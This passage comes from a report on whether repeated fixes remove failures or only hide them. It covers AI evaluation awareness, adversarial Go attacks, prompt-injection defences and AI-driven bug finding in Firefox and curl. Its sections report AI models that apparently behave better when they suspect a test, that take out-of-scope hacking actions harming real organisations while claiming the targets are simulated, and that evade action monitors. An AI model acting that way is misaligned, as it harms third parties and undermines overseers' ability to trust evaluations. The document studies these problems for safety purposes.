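For suspicion alone to explain the drop in rule-breaking to 3.1 percent, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92 percent of scenarios. This assumes that it would still break the rule in 39 percent of the scenarios where it suspected nothing, and would never break it where it suspected a test.

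The published measures of suspicion lie on either side of that figure. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. But a model can consider this without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a stricter measure from Anthropic's system card. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored how far signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. They were connected in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

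If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, it would have broken the rule in only about 5 percent of the others, so most of the improvement would be real. If it suspected a test in 96 percent, nearly all of the improvement could be due to suspicion. Neither figure comes from the sandbox test, so they can't show which is true. The Opus 5.5 result slightly favours real improvement, since that model did almost as well in the sandbox (3.3 percent) with a lower awareness score.

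The calculation also assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o4-mini not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent. The share of cases in which it voiced awareness of being tested rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. That rise is far too small to explain the improvement by itself, but the model may also have had suspicions it didn't write down.

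A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during a hacking exercise at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

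Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that reflects better training or awareness of the test. Cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for measuring how common test awareness is but barely estimating its effect on behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how much to discount the results.

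### What would separate the two explanations

If a fix removed the failure, four checks should come out differently than if it only made the failure harder to see:

| Check | If the failure is gone | If the failure is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that played no part in training | Improves about as much as the trained signal | Improves less, or gets worse |
| Failures planted before the fix | Known triggers no longer set them off | Known triggers still work, but searchers find fewer |
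| Suppressing test awareness inside the model | Failure rate hardly changes | Failure rate rises |
| Similar situations in real use | Rate close to the test result | Rate well above the test result |

Real improvement and hiding can occur together, so a result will often fall between the two columns.

### Signals kept out of training

A developer with several ways of detecting a failure should train against some of them and keep at least one out of training to check the result. In Google's accidental run, for example, the penalized words in the reasoning seemed to improve while the solutions got worse, so someone who checked only the words would have thought the penalty had worked.

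A reserved test has to be kept out of decisions as well as training. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a fix and releases the one that scores best on the reserved test. By luck alone, that version will score on average about 1.9 standard errors above its true performance, even though the test was never used in training. The team then needs another unused test to find out how good the released version is.

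Models also become familiar with tests, so a LessWrong commenter, mkatavic, suggests writing new ones for each generation of models, without direct links to the old ones, and running them on older models as well. If the new model also does better than the old one on tests that are new to both, real improvement becomes more plausible. New tests can also reveal unexpected abilities in older models. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

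This check is weak if the reserved signal depends on the same evidence as the trained one. If two monitors both read the model's reasoning, both will miss failures that the reasoning no longer reveals. A monitor that looks only at actions is more independent, but in AISI's simulated tests, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier models did. The reserved signal therefore needs its own estimate of detection probability.

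*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that might reveal the problem earlier, by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In principle, a developer could use it to see whether a fix rewards a model for not having a failure or only for not showing it. So far it is a research tool, and it can only track traits that someone has thought to measure.

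### Failures planted before the fix

When planting failures to estimate the detection rate, the team should plant them before the fix, because a failure planted afterward hasn't been through the training that might have hidden it. The team should train some known failures into a copy of the old model, then apply the fix to that copy. People who don't know what was planted search the copy for failures before and after the fix. Whoever planted the failures knows what triggers them and can check directly which ones are still there.

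Suppose searchers find 30 of 50 planted failures before the fix. The fix removes ten of the 50, and the searchers then find 16 of the remaining 40, so the detection probability has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. If the team's real searches found 0.6 new failures per fix before and 0.4 after, the effective ratio has improved by a third. But dividing each ratio by its detection probability gives an introduction ratio of 1.0 both times, so the fixes introduce new failures at the same rate as before.

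Even with 50 planted failures, the drop of 20 percentage points is only about twice its standard error. A team that planted ten would learn very little. Training failures into a model also takes a lot of work, and the results may not carry over to failures that arise in ordinary training. A failure trained in over an afternoon may be easier to remove, or easier to hide, than one that developed over months.

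Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the models it covers, based on the company's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. It also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Measurements inside the model

Reading a model's internal state can reveal test awareness that doesn't appear in its written output, but only an intervention can show whether it affects the model's behavior. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs of this unspoken awareness and then studied the effect of suppressing them.

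For the sandbox test, researchers could run the same scenarios with those signs suppressed. If Mythos 5.2 still broke the rule about 3 percent of the time, suspicion explained little of the improvement. If the rate rose back towards 39 percent, the improvement was mostly behaviour fitted to the test. Fifty scenarios would be enough to tell these results apart, since the expected number of violations is one or two at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher. Detecting a rise from 3 to 6 percent would take many hundreds of scenarios.

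Suppression can also damage a model's judgment, and a confused model may break rules for reasons unrelated to suspicion. The researchers should therefore make an equally large change to an unrelated part of the internal state and check whether violations rise as much. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the tools may have found only some of the signs of suspicion, leaving the model suspicious enough to behave well. And if developers start to train against the internal readings, those readings, too, can improve without the behaviour improving.

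### Comparison with real use

Tests are meant to predict behaviour in real use, so a large difference between the two is strong evidence that the tests mislead. Anthropic found such a difference in the summer of 2026. Its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulations but had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

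Finding such cases takes a large search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The second search found all four known incidents, which serve the same purpose as planted failures. But a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The researchers also knew about all four when they designed the search, so it may have been better at finding those than at finding others. Finding no fifth incident is reassuring, but less so than it might seem from the 481 million figure.

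For common failures, far smaller samples are enough. If a reliable monitor found no violations in about 100 real situations similar to the sandbox scenarios, the true rate would probably be below 3 percent. A monitor that catches half the violations would need about 200. But most real tasks give a model no reason to leave its sandbox, so a low rate across all use could hide a high rate in the few situations that do. A team should compare the test only with those situations, and it may find very few of them.

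Real use also reveals failures too late if they cause serious harm the first time they happen. Developers can at least use what they learn from it to improve the next set of tests. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour behind the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests will be most informative about the first models tested on them.

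## Allowing for searches that adapt to each fix

The models so far give each failure a fixed chance of being found, but real searches adapt. People buy better tools, look hardest at recent changes, and drop methods that stop working. Attackers do the same, and an AI system may itself look for ways around its restrictions. A ratio measured with one search can therefore be wrong for the next.

### How a stronger search can cross the threshold

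Take the earlier example in which each fix introduces 0.3 visible failures, all of which the team finds, and 0.9 hidden ones. If the team finds each hidden failure with probability *d*, the effective ratio is 0.3 + 0.9*d*. It reaches one at *d* = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Starting from 100 visible failures:

| Chance of finding a hidden failure | Effective ratio | Fixes until the loop ends | Failures left |
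|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 164 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 400 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1,429 | 386 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | no limit | grows with each fix |

Fixes create new failures and searching only reveals them, so better searching doesn't make the program worse, even though it looks that way. As before, each fix adds a net 0.2 failures in every row. If the team stopped after 100 fixes, the program would have about 120 failures however well the team had searched, and only the number the team knew about would differ. A weaker search would end the loop sooner because it would leave more failures unfound.

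In general, if each fix introduces *v* visible and *h* hidden failures, the critical detection probability is (1 − *v*)/*h*. When the introduction ratio, *v* + *h*, is below one, this value is above one, so no search can push the loop past the threshold. In that case, the only risk of a better search is a rush of older failures.

That rush can be large. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla, the browser's developer, on two rounds of searching with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more. Some of the bugs that Mozilla found in this period were 15 or 20 years old, so recent fixes can't have introduced them. Counting all 271 as offspring of the 22 fixes would therefore give a misleading ratio of about 12.

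### Why an unchanged search finds less and less

Testers find the easy failures first, so discoveries slow down even if most of the failures remain. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out how fast discoveries slow when testers try inputs at random and fix whatever fails.

A bug that makes a share ε of all tests fail survives *t* tests with probability e^(−ε*t*), which falls exponentially. In a large program with bugs of very different sizes ε, the share of tests that fail falls more slowly, as *A*/*t*, where *A* is a constant that depends on the program and the range of inputs. After *t* tests, bugs much larger than 1/*t* are mostly gone and those much smaller rarely cause a failure, so nearly all the remaining failures come from bugs of a size near 1/*t*. If there are about as many bugs at each scale, their contributions add up to *A*/*t*.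 Measurements on IBM's mainframe operating systems had shown this pattern years earlier.

The expected failure rate also has an upper limit that holds for any mix of bug sizes. After *t* tests, a bug of size ε adds εe^(−ε*t*) to the expected failure rate, which is never more than 1/(2.718*t*). So if the fixes are perfect, a program that began with 100 bugs is expected to fail at most about one test in 270 after 10,000 tests.

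Under the *A*/*t* rule, each doubling of testing finds about 0.69*A* bugs. With *A* = 10, a team finds about seven bugs between its 1,000th and 2,000th tests, seven more by the 4,000th and another seven by the 8,000th. If it runs 1,000 tests a week, the number it finds falls from seven a week to fewer than two, and the team might think it is nearly done. Imperfect fixes don't change the shape of the curve. Brady and colleagues mention a version in which each fix reduces the number of bugs by only 0.85 (a ratio of 0.15), which leads to a similar analysis.

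They also describe what happens when a tested program goes to a new tester, who often finds several important bugs quickly. The new tester tries different inputs, and the earlier testing had removed only the bugs that kept the program from passing. For the same reason, they suggest that testers work in parallel instead of one after another.

The cost of further discovery rises in much the same way in *fuzzing*, which means running a program automatically on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from almost 300 open-source programs. Twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time. But to find one more bug in the same time, a team may have to double its machines, and then double them again for the next. (They didn't run larger fleets. They sped up the clock on recorded runs, as if twice the machines did twice the work with no coordination costs,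 so the true cost is probably higher.)

In their worked example, Google finds no more bugs in a month on 25,000 machines. Google then uses 100 times as many machines, 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more. They estimate that an attacker with only 5 million machines has at most a 15 percent chance of finding one. That seems too low by their own rule, because 5 million is double Google's total, and five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. Either way, the number of machines needed rises steeply for an attacker who searches as the defender did. An attacker with a better method is more like Brady and colleagues' new tester.

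### Estimating what an adaptive search has missed

Testers want to use the slowdown to estimate what is left. They usually use the *Good–Turing estimator*, which divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 20 pieces of code have each run in just one of 10,000 tests, the next test should reach about 0.002 new pieces on average. Testers treat this as an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a new bug. *STADS* (2018), which set out this approach to software testing, notes that most of its methods assume the chance of each kind of result doesn't change much during testing.

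Most modern fuzzers break that assumption. They save any input that reaches new code and vary the saved inputs to make new ones. Suppose a crash needs three conditions, and one random input in 1,000 meets each. Random testing would take a billion tests on average. A fuzzer that saves an input meeting the first condition, then one meeting the first two, needs about 3,000 if its variations preserve the conditions already met. Once it has met two conditions, the chance that the next test causes a crash has risen from one in a billion to one in 1,000, which no one could have predicted from the early results.

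Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. They found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk of an adaptive campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the real risk down to that level. They propose estimators that account for the bias.

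The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high, because pieces of code tend to run together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which four pieces of code have been seen only once after 99 tests, so the estimate is 0.04. The next test enters a long branch and runs more than a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is useless as a probability because it exceeds 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 3/100. On eight benchmark programs, their estimate had a median error one-fifth that of the usual estimate, and it also did better with adaptive fuzzing.

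A team should therefore not assume that the error is always in the same direction. Both estimators also apply only to what the same fuzzer would find next.

### Searching near recent fixes

Attackers have good reasons to look near old fixes. A published fix shows where a flaw was, and an attacker who used the old flaw already understands the surrounding code. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies security flaws, tracks *zero-days*, which are flaws that attackers begin to use before a fix exists. Stone (2022) reviewed the 18 zero-days that had been detected in use by mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days from the year before.

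The share was 25 percent for 2020, according to another Project Zero post by Stone (2022). For the whole of 2022 it was 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. These cases don't all count as new failures under the rules used here:

| What went wrong | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The patch blocked one route to the flaw but left the cause | Windows and Chromium | Incomplete fix, one offspring |
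| The patch checked that a size was not too large, but not that it was large enough | Apple's iOS | Incomplete fix, one offspring |
| A later change undid a complete fix | WebKit, fixed in 2013 and undone in 2016 | New failure, but not from the original fix |
| The same bug existed in another part of the system | Google Pixel | Existing failure, no offspring |

The denominator in "nine of 18" is the number of flaws that attackers used, so the figure is also not a ratio of new failures to fixes. Vendors fix far more flaws than attackers use. If the nine variants came from 3,000 security fixes, for example, only 0.3 percent of those fixes led to a variant. The count is evidence about where attackers search. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, attributed it to attackers taking the path of least resistance.

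A search concentrated on recent changes also distorts the correction for missed failures. Suppose each fix introduces 0.3 failures, and searchers find 80 percent of these but only 20 percent of failures elsewhere. The effective ratio is 0.24. A team that planted test failures throughout the program would estimate a detection probability of about 20 percent, divide 0.24 by 0.2, and wrongly conclude that its introduction ratio was 1.2. The team should have planted the test failures in recently changed code.

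Publishing a fix can also increase the harm from the failure it removes, because many users still have the old version. Beer described graphics chip flaws that the chip's maker had fixed but that remained unpatched on Pixel, Samsung and other Android phones. AI has made this more urgent. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports signs that the model GLM 5.3 could use a Firefox patch to work out how to attack older versions. This raises the severity weight of a failure between the day its fix appears and the day users install it, without adding to the number of failures.

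### The attacker needs only one failure

A team may want to find every failure, but one is enough for an attacker. Suppose *k* failures are left, and an attacker finds each at a rate of *r* per day of searching. The attacker finds something at a rate of *kr* a day, so the first find takes 1/(*kr*) days on average. With *r* = 0.001:

| Failures left | Average days until the attacker finds one |
|---|---|
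| 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

Halving the number of failures only doubles the attacker's effort. A defender working at the same speed would need about 5,200 days on average to find all 100 failures, because the last few take so long.

The defender does better if some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose an attacker finds each of ten easy failures at a rate of 0.009 a day and each of 90 hard ones at a rate of 0.0001 a day. The first find takes about 10 days on average. Once the team has fixed the ten easy failures, it takes about 111 days. Fixing a tenth of the failures therefore makes the attack take 11 times as long, but only if the same ten are easy for the attacker to find. An attacker with a different method may start with failures that are hard for the team to find.

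Under the *A*/*t* rule, one test in *t*/*A* still fails after a team has run *t* tests, so an attacker who tests the same way needs *t*/*A* tests on average to find a failure. With *A* = 10, if the team has run a million tests, the attacker needs about 100,000. More testing by the team raises the number the attacker needs, but that number stays at a tenth of what the team has run.

Some attacks need a chain of failures. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because websites run in a restricted process that the attacker must then escape. If the attacker can search each layer separately, the search times add. With 100 failures in the outer layer and five in the inner one, the two searches take 10 + 200 = 210 days at the same *r*. Halving the number of failures adds only 10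 days in the outer layer but 200 in the inner one, so the team should work hardest on the layer with the fewest failures.

### When the system being fixed does the searching

In Arbital's shutdown story, the AI itself found ways around the patches, without anyone outside the system looking for them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's general argument, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list of penalized drugs, and later to paying humans to administer heroin.

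As in the shutdown story, each penalty leads the AI to a similar option that just escapes it. Here, though, the penalties often seem to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of something new. The new failures are therefore partly like those from new features, because they arrive as capability grows, even if no patch has side effects.

The argument has three preconditions:

- The AI searches for whatever best serves a goal, so that blocking one option leads it to a similar one.
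- There are too many nearby options for people to describe them all. In noughts and crosses, one can list every square and be sure that nothing similar is left.
- The programmers can't state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches about which positions are good, because its programmers can define checkmate.

Paul, a commenter on the entry, mostly agreed with the reasoning but doubted it would matter much. Paul thought sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of penalties, because such a design looks doomed anyway. The entry's author suggested that they might really disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

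Another reply is that training can change a system's aims as well as block particular actions. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains the difficulty by noting that the banned behaviour probably earned a high reward, so a system that still maximises the same reward has reason to do something similar. If training removes that reason, the system has less reason to turn to neighbouring behaviours too. Suppose each round of training has a 20 percent chance of removing the underlying aim and otherwise blocks only the latest behaviour. Each patch then leads to another 80 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.8, and the loop takes five patches on average. If training never changes the aim, the ratio stays at one until the alternatives run out.

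Nobody has measured that 20 percent. The insecure-code experiment described earlier showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour very broadly, though in that case for the worse. So it is doubtful that patches to trained models affect only what they target, but the broader effects may not be the ones a developer wants.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The most thorough test of repeated fixing against an adaptive search comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that learned to beat KataGo by leading it to misjudge stones that form a ring. This *cyclic attack* won 97 percent of games against the 2022 version. The opponent is weak enough overall that amateurs beat it, and a person can easily learn to defend against the attack.

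KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from such positions. The program became immune to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then deliberately repeated the cycle of fix and attack for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, with 18 percent of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it was training against, given enough search, and it also beat all the earlier attackers. But the next attacker usually learned to beat it, and so did a new attacker that had never trained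 against the intermediate defenders.

The number of *visits* below measures how much the defender searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
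| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a different network design | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, the defender needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the attackers in the nine rounds used some version of the ring, and the versions differed mainly in the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, but what the defender learned from one version didn't carry over well to the next.

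Nine rounds weren't enough to remove the weakness, however failures are counted. If each version counts as a failure, the introduction ratio may have been close to zero, with a very large starting stock. The later attackers also beat the earlier defenders, which had never had the later training, so the attackers' tricks mostly worked before the fixes and don't count as new under the rule for exposed failures. An estimate from the record of finds would still be near one, because the team fixed one version and then found another in most rounds. If the whole weakness counts as one failure, each round was an incomplete fix and the ratio was about one.

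The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, and someone who had stopped after one of those rounds might have declared success. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, also beat the defenders from all three rounds, so Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier attackers had got stuck.

No later study seems to have continued the Go experiment with more rounds. The closest recent parallel is *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), which covers eight generations of attack and defence on a simulated driving system and a humanoid robot. The advantage moved back and forth, and some failures persisted throughout. In the fifth and sixth generations of the driving study, the attackers began to target the new defence. A weakness in a newly added defence is a genuinely new failure, unlike most of those in Go. Each setup had only one run,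 so another run might have shown a different pattern.

### Attacks that became more expensive

The same Go experiments show that fixing made attacks harder. The original attacker quickly learned to win even when the undefended program searched deeply. After nine rounds of defence, the fresh attacker won only 4 percent of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving after the equivalent of about 1,400 days of training on a single graphics processor (GPU). Another new attacker also failed at high visit counts.

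The retrained attacker of 2022 needed about 1,155 more GPU-days to get back to 47 percent, and each percentage point took more compute than it had against the undefended program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* therefore suggests that, with far more defensive training, exploiting KataGo might require too much compute to be practical.

Within the nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending. Yet Tseng and colleagues also report that the ninth attacker used only 26 percent as much computing as its target, and the fresh attacker less than 5 percent. The figures are compatible if the defender's total includes KataGo's original training, as it apparently does. A developer who has already trained the program should compare the computing each side needs for a further round, but one who wants to know whether an attack can be found with little computing should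 look at the attacker's total.

Language models have had similar gains. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, then tested the defender with three established attack methods that adapt their prompts to the model. The attacks' success rates fell from 45–62 percent to 7–25 percent. As in the Go results, the reduction was large but depended on where the attacks searched. It was largest for attacks that use readable text, the kind the training had focused on.

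The kind of fix also matters. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for AI agents against hidden instructions in the material they read. If a defence tries to recognise malicious text, the attacker can keep rewording the text until some version gets through, and can repeat the search if the developers retrain the detector. The strongest defences instead restricted which sources an agent may use for the inputs to its actions. Rewording doesn't change where a piece of text came from, so the attacker has far fewer neighbouring options to try. Each of the benchmark's estimates comes from a single run, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

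Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's restricted process by tampering with *prototypes*, shared templates from which the browser's code builds its objects. Mozilla's developers froze the prototypes by default instead of patching each route. When they later read the logs of AI models searching for escapes, they found that this change had stopped many attempts to tamper with prototypes.

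Figures from real attacks are consistent with this. The number of browser zero-days known to have been used by attackers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Security Affairs attributes the fall partly to the browsers' own defences, but attackers may also have become better at avoiding detection. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* prices a chain of flaws that can take over an iPhone at $9 million, and says that brokers' prices have risen even though search tools have improved. AISLE, which sells security products, explains the rise by arguing that each new tool makes some hard flaws easy to find and reveals a harder set behind them. High prices are good evidence that the best-defended systems are expensive to attack, but not that those systems are running out of failures.

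### Whether AI bug finding is running out of bugs

In 2026 AI models gave old software a much stronger search than it had ever faced. Firefox has the best figures:

| Period | Security fixes or listed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 fixes a month |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 fixes a month |
| April 2026 | 423 fixes in the month |
| Late September 2026 | 76 vulnerabilities in one announcement |
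| Late October 2026 | 167 fixes in one release |

The April total included 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. Those 111 were split roughly evenly among Mythos Preview finds fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found with other techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. The September figure comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), and the October figure from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

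Changes in release timing and bug reporting affect the last three rows, so they shouldn't be read as a decline and a partial recovery. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, also explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them under one official number. They warn that such counts aren't a reliable measure of security.

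Developers still have many vulnerabilities to fix. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reported in late November that security fixes took 27 percent of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Google's Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). A new model behaves much like a new tester, so we would expect it to find more vulnerabilities even after a very thorough search with an older model.

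Some of the later bugs may also be side effects of the earlier fixes. At the ratios of 0.05 to 0.3 estimated for mature software, April's 423 fixes would have introduced about 20 to 130 new failures, though many of those wouldn't be security holes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the large number of vulnerabilities found by AI could cause more outages if developers handle them badly. The published Firefox figures don't separate bugs introduced by recent fixes from older ones, so we can't calculate the ratio for Firefox from them.

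Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't "bottomed on all the latent bugs" but was pleased with its progress. Its Firefox technology chief, Bobby Holley, is more confident. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, he calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can at last find them all. The number is surely finite at any given moment, but it can reach zero only if developers fix old bugs faster than fixes and new features add more. Brady and colleagues' rule also implies that the last bugs will take by far the most searching. Mozilla also planned to scan each patch as it enters the code, which would catch many side effects before release.

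A team can make real progress even while the number of bugs it finds each month stays level. Under the *A*/*t* rule, it finds the same number of bugs each time it doubles its total testing. If better models let it double that total every few months, the monthly count stays about level, although each successive test is less likely to find a bug. The number of bugs found per test would fall, but the number found per month needn't fall until the amount of testing per month stops growing.

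Reports to the open-source project curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, give more detail on the quality of the finds. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote in October that the maintainers were overloaded and saw no end to the reports. The maintainers began to handle all but the most serious ones in public so that more people could help. In early November, an automatic scan by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that Anthropic's own analysis rated one of them medium and the other 44 low.

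Most of the reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities. By 14 November the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered nearly all the others ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. A week later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* described a calmer week with eight new reports, none of which the maintainers confirmed as a vulnerability.

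This could be the start of a decline, but eight reports are far too few to tell. If one report in nine is a real vulnerability, as in the scan, eight reports would contain none about 39 percent of the time. The project also had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and Anthropic had recently found a high-severity one. The low ratings are somewhat more encouraging, since they suggest that this kind of search now mostly finds minor problems in curl.

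A project could get a clearer answer by running the same model with the same instructions for the same time on every release, and tracing each bug it finds to the change that introduced it. If each run found fewer old bugs, the search would be using up the old bugs it can find. The number of bugs traced to recent fixes would give the effective ratio for that search. Running the newest model as well would show how much the old one was missing.

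## Deciding whether to keep patching

A team that has measured its ratio still has to choose between fixing more, slowing down, undoing recent changes and starting again. It can reach a decision in seven steps:

1. Decide what counts as one failure.
2. Estimate the effective ratio, with a range.
3. Correct it for failures that people will find late.
4. Estimate the detection probability.
5. Measure the ratio again with the strongest search available.
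6. Calculate the harm that would remain under each plan.
7. Choose a plan.

The worked example is an invented program that hospitals use to order medicines. Its team can make 60 fixes a month.

### From a bug list to a range

The team has 190 open reports, but some describe the same failure and others ask for new features. Counting only problems that need their own fix leaves 120 failures. The team writes this rule down before it counts anything else, because changing the rule later would also change the ratio.

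Next, it follows 200 older fixes for six months each and traces 48 new failures to them, a ratio of 0.24 new failures per fix. It can trace only 80 percent of the failures it finds, so the ratio may be 0.30. Sampling error widens the range to 0.17–0.39.

Six months is too short, though. The team's oldest records show that only 60 percent of the side effects eventually found had turned up by then. Dividing the six-month ratio by 0.6 gives 0.40 to 0.50, or 0.28 to 0.64 with sampling error. If the team stopped here, it would conclude that the ratio is well below 1 and the loop converges.

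It then plants 40 failures in a copy of the recently changed code, and its usual search finds 20. A detection probability of 50 percent puts the introduction ratio at 0.8 to 1.0, so each fix may add about as many failures as it removes. (The usual search has to include a stand-in for long use by customers. If it were only one run of the tests, dividing by 50 percent would count late discoveries twice.)

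Finally, outside testers with a newer AI model search the program before and after each of 60 recent fixes. They find 54 new failures, or 0.90 per fix, with a range of 0.66 to 1.14. They also find 36 of the 40 planted failures, a detection rate of 0.9, so the estimated introduction ratio is 0.90/0.9, or 1.0.

The range for the ratio now includes one. If the true ratio is 0.9, showing that it is below one would take about 360 fixes, or six months' work, and the team has to decide before then.

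### Comparing plans by the harm they leave

The team weights severe failures, such as a wrong dose, at 20 and minor ones at 1. Of the 120 known failures, 20 are severe. The strongest search finds 80 more in the whole program, ten of them severe, and has probably missed about nine, one of them severe. That makes 209 failures with a total weight of 798.

Three of the 54 failures introduced by the 60 fixes were severe. An average fix therefore introduces one failure with an average weight of about 2.1. On average, the possible plans lead to these results:

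| Plan | Fixes | Failures left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix nothing | 0 | 209 | 798 |
| Fix everything the usual search finds | 240 | 209 | 545 |
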